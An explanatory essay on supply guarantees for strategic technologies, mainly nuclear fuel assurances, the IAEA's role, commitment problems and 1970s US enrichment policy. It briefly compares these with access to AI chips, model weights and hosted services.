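# Multilateral Supply Guarantees for Strategic Technologies: Nuclear Fuel, Other Goods and AI

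## What is guaranteed, and how nuclear fuel and AI services reach their buyers

A supply guarantee is a commitment by states, firms or an international body that an eligible buyer will still get a good if its normal supplier stops delivering for political reasons. Governments have argued longest about such guarantees for nuclear fuel, where they are usually called "supply assurances" or "fuel assurances". Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries sell, and a country that has spent billions of dollars on a reactor does not want to lose its fuel supply over a quarrel with a seller.

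In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, called for multinational control of the most sensitive fuel plants and for assured supplies to legitimate users. By 2009 there were eleven proposals for guaranteed fuel, according to François Carrel-Billiard and Christine Wing in the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010), and most of the governments behind them were sellers. A similar question has since come up for artificial intelligence (AI), where access to two models stopped and then resumed in June 2026.

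### Which risks a guarantee covers

Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, separates political interruptions of supply from commercial and non-proliferation ones. A political interruption happens when a government forbids its companies to supply a customer for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. A commercial interruption happens when a company fails to deliver because, for example, its plant broke down or it ran out of money. Most proposals leave the buyer to find another seller when this happens, and they don't protect the buyer from price rises either. A non-proliferation interruption happens when a supplier stops deliveries because the IAEA has found the buyer in breach of its promise not to seek nuclear weapons, and none of the proposals protect against this.

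Actual cases do not always fit these categories neatly. EURODIF, an enrichment company based in France in which Iran held an indirect share, refused to deliver enriched uranium to Iran on the ground that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran regarded the refusal as political. A guarantee takes effect only after someone has established that its trigger, the event that activates it, has occurred, and EURODIF and Iran would have described the event differently. Yudin raises the possibility of a wider guarantee that would cover any interruption unrelated to proliferation, including commercial ones. Nobody would then have to investigate motives, but the guarantor would be insuring buyers against ordinary business failure.

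Political cut-offs of nuclear fuel have been rare. Yudin, writing in 2010, knew of only a few, all more than thirty years old. *A guide*, Maden's work on the fuel cycle, describes a newer case, in which Russia restricted its exports to the United States after a 2024 US law banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium until the end of 2040.

### Six design questions

Two schemes can both promise fuel and differ in nearly everything else. Carrel-Billiard and Wing compare them by asking six questions.

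1. What is assured? The promise may cover raw uranium, the gas that enrichment plants take in, enriched uranium, or finished fuel for a particular reactor. Most proposals cover enriched uranium.
2. To whom? It may extend to every state that has or wants nuclear power, or only to states without plants for enrichment or for reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel, which is the other route to weapon material). Most proposals aim at newcomers to nuclear power without shutting others out.
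3. How? One supplier can agree to step in for another. A fuel bank can hold a stock, or a claim on somebody else's stock. Suppliers can lease fuel, buyers can become part-owners of an enrichment plant, or the IAEA can oversee a plant on territory that no single state controls.
4. By whom? Fuel companies, governments and the IAEA can each stand behind the promise, alone or together.
5. On what conditions? The basic one is that a contract has gone unfilled because the supplier's government and the customer's government have fallen out. Buyers must also meet non-proliferation obligations. The proposals disagree over whether a buyer must accept extra inspections or give up enrichment.
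6. Who decides? Someone has to rule on whether the interruption was political and on whether the buyer qualifies.

According to the International Peace Institute paper, states disagree mainly over the last two questions. The answer to the fourth question also affects the answer to the sixth. If governments give the guarantee, they presumably choose who rules on eligibility, so a government that caused a cut-off could influence whether it counts as one.

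### From the mine to the reactor

Uranium passes through four industries, often in four different countries, before it reaches a reactor. Maden gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Britain and made into fuel in Sweden for a reactor in South Africa.

Mining has the most sellers of any stage in the nuclear fuel supply chain. More than a dozen countries produce uranium, although Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia produce about two thirds of it. Producers dissolve the uranium out of the ore, purify it and dry it into a powder called yellowcake. They sell most of the yellowcake directly to electricity companies under contracts of three to fifteen years.

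The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains that enrichment works on a gas. A conversion plant therefore first turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride. Five companies do this commercially, in Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States. They produced about 42,000 tonnes in 2022 against a licensed capacity of 62,000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Conversion and Deconversion*. Estimates put Russia and China's combined share at more than half, and the one American plant made nothing. ConverDyn, which markets that plant's output, announced plans in February 2026 to expand production there and is considering a sister plant, according to World Nuclear News' *ConverDyn considering building Metropolis 2.0 plant, conference told*.

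Enrichment, the sensitive step, raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction in a reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas rapidly, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 collect near the wall and the lighter ones towards the centre. A plant repeats this through many centrifuges. Uranium enriched to below 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), while weapons usually use uranium enriched to 90% or more.

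Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade material than those percentages suggest. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. A plant that loses none of the seven must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, another 140 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. The count is rough, because real plants lose some uranium-235 and effort is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it gives the right picture. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material.

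The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, points out that weapons uranium would have to come from a plant specially designed to make it. Yudin stresses that the same equipment can make both reactor fuel and weapons uranium. Both statements can be true because the two kinds of plant can arrange the same machines differently. Yudin adds that centrifuge plants are hard to detect and easy to convert. This is the main reason governments worry about who enriches uranium and hardly at all about who mines it.

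Enrichment also has very few sellers. The World Nuclear Association's *Appendix 1* counts four worldwide. Orano of France, Rosatom of Russia and Urenco, which has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, serve the international market, while China's CNNC mainly serves its domestic market. Buyers need a long time to switch away from any of them. S&P Global reports that Russia's share of enrichment deliveries to the European Union slipped from 23.6% in 2024 to 22.6% in 2025, while the quantity rose.

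Fabrication, the last step, turns the enriched gas into a ceramic powder, presses the powder into pellets about a centimetre across, seals the pellets in metal tubes and fixes the tubes into a frame called an assembly. A large reactor of the most common type may hold 193 assemblies containing some 18 million pellets. Before fabrication, one seller's uranium is much like another's, but an assembly has to fit the reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication* explains that Western pressurised-water reactors use assemblies with a square arrangement of rods, while Russian ones, known as VVERs, use hexagonal assemblies. National regulators must also license the fuel. Four companies dominate the international market for the most common reactor types: Framatome, Global Nuclear Fuel, Westinghouse and Russia's TVEL. The company that built a reactor usually supplies its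 first fuel too.

World capacity to fabricate nuclear fuel far exceeds demand, but that does little to help an operator whose reactor only one company can supply. Westinghouse made fuel for a plant in Finland that uses VVERs, a Russian reactor design, in 2001–07. Yet in 2015 the EU was still paying for design work on a second source of fuel for its Russian-built reactors. By the end of 2025, every EU operator of a VVER finally had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. One of the new European production lines, at Lingen in Germany, will still work under licence from the Russian fuel company TVEL.

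Most proposals promise enriched uranium, which a company must still make into the right fuel assemblies before it can refuel a reactor. Operators refuel every 12 to 18 months and replace a third or a quarter of the core each time, so a reactor that has just refuelled can run for a year or more after deliveries stop. The buyer's buffer is this interval between a cut-off and the harm it causes.

### The IAEA, safeguards and Article IV

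The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five undertake to pursue disarmament, and Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of every member to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

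Article III obliges the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors audit each country's records of its material, track the material with containment and surveillance measures, and visit the sites. The standard agreement applies only to what a country declares. In 1997, after secret weapons work came to light in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. States may decline the protocol, and when Yudin wrote, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria had declined it.

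Article IV does not mention enrichment, but its term "production" could include it. Yudin cites an IAEA expert group that concluded in 2005 that a binding rule confining sensitive fuel work to multilateral plants would change the article's scope. Under the current treaty, a member may build an enrichment plant, open it to inspectors, and come within what Yudin calls a "screwdriver turn" of nuclear weapons without breaking any rule. Governments that object have no grounds in the treaty to forbid this, but they can try to make the plant seem unnecessary, for example by guaranteeing fuel supplies. The IAEA is an obvious guarantor because its statute allows it to acquire nuclear material and supply it to members, which is also the legal basis for its own fuel bank.

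### The AI chain

AI services also depend on a few specialised firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small number of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the production of the lithography machines that print their circuits. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres that draw large amounts of power, and the resulting processing capacity is called compute. A developer uses compute first to train a model, which means adjusting the numbers, called weights, that make it up, and then to run copies of the model for users.

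A buyer can enter this chain by buying chips or renting capacity in someone else's data centre. It can also download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and run, or pay for hosted access, which means using a model over a network while the developer keeps the weights.

Whether a buyer receives chips, model weights or hosted access determines what the supplier can later take away. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but chips already in the buyer's data centre normally keep working, so in that respect they resemble centrifuges more than fuel. Trained models are much harder to withhold than hardware, as Sastry and colleagues observe, and once the weights are public nobody can recall them. Hosted access, however, can be switched off by the developer, and the customer has no stock to fall back on, whereas a reactor operator has the fuel already in its core.

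### Two aims that can conflict

Suppliers may want a guarantee both to reassure the buyer and to discourage it from building its own capacity. One promise can do both, up to a point. Yudin lists the wish for secure fuel and a lack of confidence in existing suppliers among the reasons a state might build an enrichment plant, and a believable guarantee weakens both. It does much less to dissuade a state that wants to sell enriched uranium, gain prestige or keep a weapons option open. Cost may not deter such a state either. A newcomer's centrifuges would be decades behind the best and its enriched uranium would probably be more expensive, but fuel accounts for only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a government can treat the extra expense as an insurance premium.

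The conflict begins when the supplier asks the buyer to renounce having its own plant. The possibility of building one is part of the buyer's outside option, or what it could do without the guarantee. A buyer that gives this up depends more on the supplier's promise and so needs more reassurance. President George W. Bush proposed such an exchange in 2004. States that renounced enrichment and reprocessing would get reliable fuel at reasonable cost, and exporters would refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Yudin finds these two halves partly contradictory, because a buyer that wants cheap and reliable fuel should want many sellers, and the plan would have limited their number. South Africa's minerals and energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned against creating "another kind of cartel".

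By 2010 most proposals no longer required buyers to give up enrichment. This made them easier for buyers to accept but gave suppliers less in return. Yudin expected a fuel bank to reduce the incentive to enrich, but only modestly, and Carrel-Billiard and Wing doubted that the feasible schemes would have much effect on what states decided to build. Some buyers still objected. When the IAEA's board voted in November 2009 on a Russian fuel reserve that required no state to give up enrichment, eight members voted against it and three abstained.

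## Why a supplier's promise is hard to make binding

A buyer of nuclear fuel has the most bargaining power before it builds a reactor, when it can still choose among designs and sellers have to compete for its order. Once it has built a reactor that accepts only certain fuel, it has few other suppliers to turn to. The economist Oliver Williamson (1985) called this change the "fundamental transformation". The supplier may have sincerely promised never to exploit the buyer's dependence, but it made that promise before the buyer depended on it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party would gain if others believed its promise, but everyone can see that it may later gain more by breaking it.

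Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of threats between states, gives an example from the sugar trade. Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, made a trade agreement with Washington in 1876, and its sugar growers came to rely on American buyers. The United States used that leverage during talks to renew the agreement, demanding exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Hawaii stood to lose a market rather than a supply, but a buyer of nuclear fuel can face the same kind of pressure. A reactor runs for much longer than a uranium contract lasts, so the buyer has to renegotiate several times after becoming dependent.

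### The contract and the export licence

A promise to supply fuel usually depends on both a company, which signs a contract to deliver, and its government, which grants the export licence. If the government refuses the licence, the company cannot lawfully deliver. The buyer might sue for damages, but supply contracts commonly excuse a seller whose own government has forbidden delivery, and damages would not replace the missing fuel. The buyer can therefore learn little about the risk of a political cut-off from a company's long record of punctual deliveries. A United States law of 1978, for example, attached new conditions to exports that companies had already agreed to make. Britain later offered buyers a guarantee about the licence itself.

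A government other than the seller's can also stop a delivery. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in the United States. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes this reach to the few heavily used hubs through which companies, looking for efficiency, send their payments, data and goods. Each new user makes a hub more attractive to the next. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Weaponised interdependence is the use of such a position to coerce other states.

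The main example is SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. It had itself become a chokepoint, because the United States and its allies could cut off a country's banks from the network if they agreed to do so.

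Hosting a hub does not by itself give a state this power. Farrell and Newman note that the United States also hosts much of the internet's infrastructure but had no law or agency that would let it order American internet companies to cut other countries off, so it could only monitor traffic. In nuclear fuel, export licensing provides the legal power, and enrichment, with four sellers worldwide, looks more like a hub than uranium mining does. Applying the argument to nuclear fuel extends it beyond finance and the internet, the only cases Farrell and Newman tested, in what they called a "plausibility probe". They also think the argument fails for goods with many sellers, such as oil, because no state controls a single point through which the trade has to pass.

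### When a buyer should rely on imports

A buyer can weigh these risks with a simple calculation. It should rely on imports if

p · L · (1 − q · c) < K

where

- p is the chance of a cut-off in any one year;
- L is the loss that a cut-off would cause if the buyer had no guarantee;
- q is the chance that the guarantor honours the guarantee once a cut-off has happened;
- c is the share of the loss that the guarantee covers if the guarantor honours it;
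- K is the extra cost per year of self-supply, compared with importing.

The left-hand side is the loss that the buyer should expect in an average year.

In an invented example, self-supply would cost a buyer an extra $100m a year. A cut-off would cost it $1bn and has a 15% chance of happening each year, so without a guarantee the expected loss is $150m a year and building its own plant is cheaper. A guarantee would cover 60% of the loss if honoured. If the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the guarantor will keep its word, the expected loss falls to $78m a year and importing is cheaper. If it puts that chance at 30%, the expected loss is $123m and building is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 56%.

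On the same figures, a guarantee can change a buyer's decision only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is between 10% and 25%. Below 10%, the buyer should import even without a guarantee. Above 25%, it should build its own supply even if the guarantor is certain to pay, because the guarantee leaves 40% of the loss uncovered, and the expected cost of that share is higher than the cost of self-supply. Political cut-offs have been rare, so most buyers are probably well below 10%, and a guarantee may change fewer decisions than its supporters hope. A state on bad terms with all the main suppliers may be above 25%.

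A buffer reduces L, the loss from a cut-off. Suppose the buyer keeps enough spare fuel to lower that loss from $1bn to $600m. Even if it trusts the guarantor only 30%, its expected loss is then about $74m, and importing makes sense as long as the stock costs less than about $26m a year. The buyer also doesn't have to trust anyone to get this benefit, if the fuel is on its own territory and fits its reactor.

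### Why the guarantee weakens when the buyer needs it

So far q has been fixed, but it depends on the kind of dispute that caused the cut-off. A supplier's government that wants a cut-off to hurt will try to stop the buyer from finding fuel elsewhere. Pauly describes how states that apply pressure recruit others so that the target cannot replace what it has lost. The supplier's government may well approach some of the guarantors. A guarantor can easily step in when the quarrel is minor, but in a major one it would have to side with the buyer against an ally.

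A separate dispute can keep a guarantor from delivering, even when the recipient has met its side of the deal. This happened to Iran in 2023 with money instead of fuel. In August the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five American detainees, with Qatar as the guarantor overseeing the money's release. Iran freed the detainees in September and the money reached Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

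A buyer that uses averages will underestimate this problem, because the guarantee fails mostly in the disputes that cost the most. Keep the earlier figures for p, c and K, but suppose that half of all cut-offs come from small quarrels, which cost the buyer $400m and in which the guarantor is 95% likely to act. The other half come from serious disputes, which cost $1.6bn and in which the guarantor is only 30% likely to act. The average loss is still $1bn and the average q is 62.5%, which gives an expected loss of $94m, so importing looks better. Calculating the two kinds of dispute separately gives an expected loss of $111m, so the buyer should build.

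### When a supplier keeps its word

The supplier's side has a rule as well. It should honour the promise as long as

G < H + V

where G is what it would gain by cutting the buyer off, H is the value of any pledge it would forfeit, and V is the value today of the future trade it would lose.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trade brings the supplier $50m a year and that the supplier discounts the future at 10% a year. If the trade continued indefinitely, it would be worth $500m today. If the supplier has also pledged $100m, it has $600m to lose by cutting the buyer off. It will do so for a political gain it values at $700m, but not for one it values at $400m.

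This assumes that the buyer would take all its business elsewhere. A buyer with no alternative will come back once the dispute is over. If the supplier expects to lose only a fifth of the trade, its loss falls to $200m including the pledge, and it will cut the buyer off for a gain of $400m. The buyer's alternatives therefore give the supplier a reason to keep its promise. A buyer that gives up the right to build its own plant weakens the promise it gets in return. In this example, the supplier would have to raise its pledge from $100m to more than $300m to make cutting the buyer off unprofitable again.

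The two layers of the promise complicate the calculation further, because the company loses the trade while its government gets the political gain. A government will put a low value on V if it cares little about the company's profits, and may put a higher value on it if it owns the company.

#### Hostages

The pledge H comes from the old practice of rulers handing over family members as hostages to show that they would keep a treaty. Firms can pledge money or equipment in a similar way. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) analysed how such hostages support trade, and observed that believable promises and believable threats both appear mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that they cannot undo. Threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage, while commitments involve acts by both parties that protect the relationship.

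Most fuel deals lack that reciprocity. The buyer's reactor is already a kind of hostage, because it loses much of its value if the fuel stops, but the supplier has often put up nothing comparable. The supplier could deposit money that it would forfeit after a cut-off, or place a stock of fuel where it could not reclaim it.

Someone has to hold the hostage, and a critical study note on Williamson's article objects that the holder will keep or return it depending on which benefits the holder more at the time, so the arrangement adds nothing. The objection has some force if the buyer holds the hostage, because the buyer would then have a reason to claim that the supplier had broken the deal. A hostage that is valuable to the supplier but of little use to the holder avoids much of this temptation. A neutral holder might avoid it too, but the buyer would have to trust that holder to resist pressure,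 which Qatar did not do in 2023.

#### Reputation

Reputation adds to V. If two other customers of the same size would also leave after a cut-off, the supplier in the example has $1.6bn to lose instead of $600m. Those customers will leave only if they hear about the cut-off, blame the supplier for it and have somewhere else to go.

Medieval merchants dealt with a similar problem by organising. A ruler could promise foreign traders safety and then rob one of them, because losing one trader's business hardly mattered to him. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made the ruler's promise believable because their members could all stop trading with him at once. Rulers therefore had reason to encourage guilds. Trade grew after the guilds formed, whereas it should have shrunk if they were merely cartels, as others have seen them. Fuel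 buyers have no equivalent of the guild. Each signs its own contracts, and a buyer that is friendly with the supplier's government may think another buyer deserved to be cut off.

Even buyers that do not protest may change their plans. Farrell and Newman report that the initial US decision to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains appears to have made China's government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and the need to make its own. They expect states to stay in a network until the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits, which is the buyer's rule. They also argue that the United States would lose more if its European allies left than if its rivals did, because the allies are better able to set up alternatives. A supplier that considers only the state it is punishing will therefore underestimate V.

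### Threats that undermine promises

A supplier of nuclear fuel usually wants to promise a buyer that it will never cut off supply if the buyer follows the rules on weapons, and that it will if the buyer breaks them. Pauly shows why it is difficult to make both promises believable. He studies coercion, in which one state threatens another to change its behaviour, and argues that threats fail unless the target also believes that complying will spare it from punishment. Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make this assurance less credible, which he calls the assurance dilemma. A supplier with tight control over the buyer's fuel can make a convincing threat, but the same control lets it cut off a buyer that has done nothing wrong.

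The assurance Pauly discusses is narrower than a supply guarantee because it is only a promise to withhold a punishment. But the reasons he gives for disbelieving it also apply to supply guarantees.

A supplier's promise is hard to make binding partly because the stronger state often wants several things at once. South Africa's leaders, under pressure in the 1970s and 1980s over both nuclear weapons and apartheid, concluded that giving way on the weapons would not free them from sanctions. Similarly, a fuel buyer that accepts every inspection may still lose its supply over a war or a trade dispute. Pauly proposes tying each demand to its own punishment. A fuel supplier would commit in writing to stop deliveries only if the buyer breached its non-proliferation duties.

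The party making the promise may also lose control of the punishment. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which might have prevented a president from rewarding Russian concessions. Targets also fear that complying will reveal something that provokes new demands. In the 1990s Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew about its past weapons programmes. A guarantee that requires extra inspections could deter a state in that position, although suppliers may not regret losing such a customer.

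The record of pressure on nuclear programmes suggests that these obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a programme by threatening sanctions or force, 15 of which won concessions. By comparison, estimates of the success rate for American threats of all kinds range from 18% to 31%. He attributes part of the difference to the care states took with assurances in the nuclear cases. His count of successes is generous, however, because it includes any concession, even a temporary one.

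He also finds that a target may accept a deal if it trusts the other side for the near future, even if it has doubts about later years. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 on that basis, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. A fuel buyer is less able to take that risk because it needs deliveries for as long as its reactor runs.

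Suppliers could reassure buyers by giving up the power to cut them off, but they have a reason to keep it, since the threat of a cutoff may deter nuclear weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work against the spread of nuclear weapons but that selection effects hide this. States that fear sanctions never start a weapons programme, so the sanctions we observe fall mostly on the states least likely to yield.

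### What the two rules leave out

The buyer's rule treats an enrichment plant only as a way to avoid fuel shortages. If the plant also brings prestige or a step towards a weapon, the buyer should subtract the value of these benefits from K. If a government values them at $30m a year, the net cost of self-supply falls to $70m, and the guarantee that held the expected loss to $78m is no longer good enough. If it values them at $100m a year, self-supply has no net cost and no guarantee can make imports the better choice.

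Some states also want nuclear capability so that they can threaten to build weapons and offer to renounce them in return for concessions (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2018) model this bargaining. They find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one, and that the parties are most likely to make it either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Early deals rely on the threat of sanctions, while late deals rely on the stronger threat of immediate attack but must also offer the state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse the early one and carry on building. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of such deals supports these predictions.

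A fuel guarantee resembles an early offer, since it comes before the buyer has a plant, and the penalty for cheating is mainly the loss of fuel. If Bas and Coe are right, it will appeal least to the states that suppliers worry about most, because those states can expect better terms if they wait. The many buyers with no interest in weapons will judge the guarantee only on cost and reliability.

But the buyer's rule also leaves out the danger of waiting. In a related model by Bas and Coe, a state watching another's nuclear programme sees it only imperfectly. It waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks, sometimes by mistake, so even a country that enriches uranium only for its reactors runs some risk. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran's programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack" and left the country less secure. If a plant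 brought a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $5bn, that risk would add $50m a year to K. The buyer with the unreliable guarantor faced an expected loss of $123m and was going to build, but with this addition it would do better to import.

Finally, both rules treat a state as a single decision-maker with steady aims. Bell et al. (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, attribute the long-term credibility of American non-proliferation deals to domestic consensus, which kept policy stable across administrations. Without that consensus, a later Congress or president can take back what an earlier one offered. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress and the executive consult more closely on such deals so that later sanctions would be less likely to violate them. Short terms of office also matter for the supplier's rule. The supplier with $600m to lose counted all its future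 trade with the buyer. A government that counted only the next four years would value that trade at about $158m, or $258m with the pledge, and would cut the buyer off for the $400m gain that the more patient supplier turned down.

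## How suppliers changed the terms of nuclear fuel supply in the 1970s

Until the mid-1970s, almost every country outside the Soviet bloc that ran reactors on enriched uranium depended on the US government to enrich it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which managed both the American weapons programme and civil nuclear power, owned three enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. It had built them for the military and had capacity to spare. In 1975 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, found that no other country yet enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale.

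The AEC offered good terms. Its policy was to supply a reactor throughout its economic life and to charge foreign and American customers the same price, which only covered the government's costs. From 1969 to 1972 it sold "requirements" contracts, which could last 30 years. Customers ordered what their reactors turned out to need, 180 days ahead, and could leave without penalty if they gave a few years' notice. Washington's agreements with other governments also promised "equitable access" to the plants, and officials had told those governments that this meant first come, first served.

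In return, the United States kept a prior consent right, which meant that a customer needed American approval to reprocess the fuel or transfer it to a third country. As Neff and Jacoby explain in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (1979), an MIT study for the US Department of Energy, nobody thought this very restrictive when the agreements were new, because all sides expected reactors to run partly on recovered plutonium eventually. The clause became much more important once the US government changed its position on plutonium.

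### The order books close in 1974

In 1973 the AEC replaced the requirements contracts with long-term fixed-commitment contracts. A customer had to sign eight years before its first delivery, commit to ten years of purchases and pay heavy charges if it postponed or withdrew. The AEC wanted firm orders so that it could plan new capacity, which it hoped private companies would build. The change also shifted risk to the electricity companies, which would have to pay for enrichment even if their reactors were late.

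Customers that needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974. At the end of May, the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for seven reactors. A month later it had requests for 33. GAO attributed part of the rush to the oil crisis, which had made governments speed up their nuclear plans, and some of the rest to doubts about whether new European enrichment plants would be ready on time. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, also pointed to the price. In *Opening Statement* (Ray 1974), she told Congress that American enrichment was "an extraordinary and unique bargain" and that customers might have exaggerated how soon they would need it.

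By the deadline the AEC had more requests than it could meet. GAO gives the totals in megawatts of reactor capacity:

| | American customers | Foreign customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 205,000 | 68,000 | 273,000 |
| Requests still waiting | 16,000 | 75,000 | 91,000 |
| Total | 221,000 | 143,000 | 364,000 |

The AEC could not lawfully sell more than its plants could produce. It estimated that they could fuel 290,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, or 320,000 if it used more natural uranium for each unit of fuel. Even the higher figure left it 44,000 megawatts short.

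On 9 June the AEC had stopped signing contracts while it worked out what to do, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. In August it announced that all 15 waiting American requests would get firm contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators let American reactors burn recycled plutonium, which would reduce demand for enriched uranium. Nixon declared on the same day that the United States would supply these customers regardless, but the government had no plant available to produce the fuel. Officials hoped that a private company would build one, but none had committed to doing so, and the government's stockpile could fill the gap only temporarily.

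The AEC also departed from first come, first served. Under that rule, Japan, which had applied early, would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 requests, and Western Europe for one of its 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. It moved a sixth to Puerto Rico, the only American applicant that would otherwise have missed out. Customers who had understood "equitable access" to mean that contracts would be awarded in order of application learned that the AEC could change the order.

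No customer with a signed contract lost fuel, so a guarantee against political interruptions would not have been triggered. But the US Atomic Energy Commission had refused new customers, which mattered to any country planning a reactor. Neff and Jacoby attribute the changes mainly to the wish to plan capacity and hand enrichment to private firms. Some foreigners suspected that the US government wanted to push them into ordering American reactors. The timing could also have suggested an attempt to lock in customers before European enrichment plants could compete.

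The shortage largely reflected contracts for more fuel than reactors needed. In 1979 William Voigt, who ran enrichment at the Department of Energy, briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which by then licensed nuclear exports. The transcript, *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), records him agreeing that reactors clearly could not have used fuel as fast as customers had contracted for it. In 1975 the government had let customers postpone or cancel free of charge. According to Neff and Jacoby, only 27 of the 45 conditional contracts ever came into being, and 25 of those customers later withdrew. When a commissioner asked why the government had not acted differently, given the "terrific impact" of closing the order books, Voigt replied that earlier administrations had been trying to privatise enrichment, through a bill that Congress never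 passed.

The new contracts also disturbed the uranium market. Customers had to deliver natural uranium to the enrichment plants on a fixed schedule, so they all sought it at once. The price rose from $6.50 a pound in June 1973 to $42.90 in January 1978. Neff and Jacoby think the main causes were these contracts and the American reactor builder Westinghouse, which had sold uranium it did not have and announced in 1975 that it would not deliver.

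### India's test and the uranium embargoes

On 18 May 1974, during the rush for American contracts, India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful uses. India argued that the agreement allowed peaceful explosions. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation with India. In December, Canada told its other customers that it wanted to renegotiate their agreements too, and that the new conditions would apply to uranium they had already contracted to buy.

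Canada wanted a veto over reprocessing and over transfers to other countries. Japan, Switzerland and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, would not agree. Canada set a deadline of December 1975, extended it twice by six months and then stopped uranium exports.

The embargo does not clearly fit either of the categories Yudin later used. Canada imposed it to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it was not political in his sense, but the IAEA had not found any breach by the buyers either. A guarantee drafted around those two categories might have left Japan without cover in 1977. The guarantor would have had to decide whether a supplier causes a political interruption when it changes its non-proliferation rules halfway through a contract.

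No reactor lost power during the embargo. Canadian officials told Neff and Jacoby that they had checked beforehand that it would not directly affect energy supply. They could be fairly confident because uranium takes nearly two years to pass through the later stages of processing and customers held stocks. The embargo also hurt Canada by holding up contracts worth more than $300m, and the Canadian uranium industry pressed for a settlement. The embargo was over by early 1978, after Japan granted Canada the right to approve reprocessing and transfers and Euratom agreed only to notify and consult Canada for the time being. Neff and Jacoby call concessions of this kind a "sovereign" cost, meaning that the buyer gives up some political freedom as well as money.

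Australia withdrew from the market for longer. A newly elected Labor government restricted uranium exports in 1972, and Australia stayed out until 1976. Buyers mostly lost future supply they had been counting on rather than deliveries already under way. Under its 1978 agreement with Finland, Australia had a say over re-exports and reprocessing and could suspend shipments if Finland broke the safeguards rules.

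### The US Act of March 1978

American policy changed more slowly. In March 1975 the NRC's commissioners began to examine sensitive exports themselves, which delayed licences. Many foreigners took this for an export ban, and West Germany's research minister said it showed why his country should become as independent as possible in energy. Then France and West Germany agreed to sell reprocessing and enrichment technology abroad, and the American government concluded that inspections alone could not stop such technology from spreading weapons. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed reprocessing in the United States and began to ask customers to accept new conditions.

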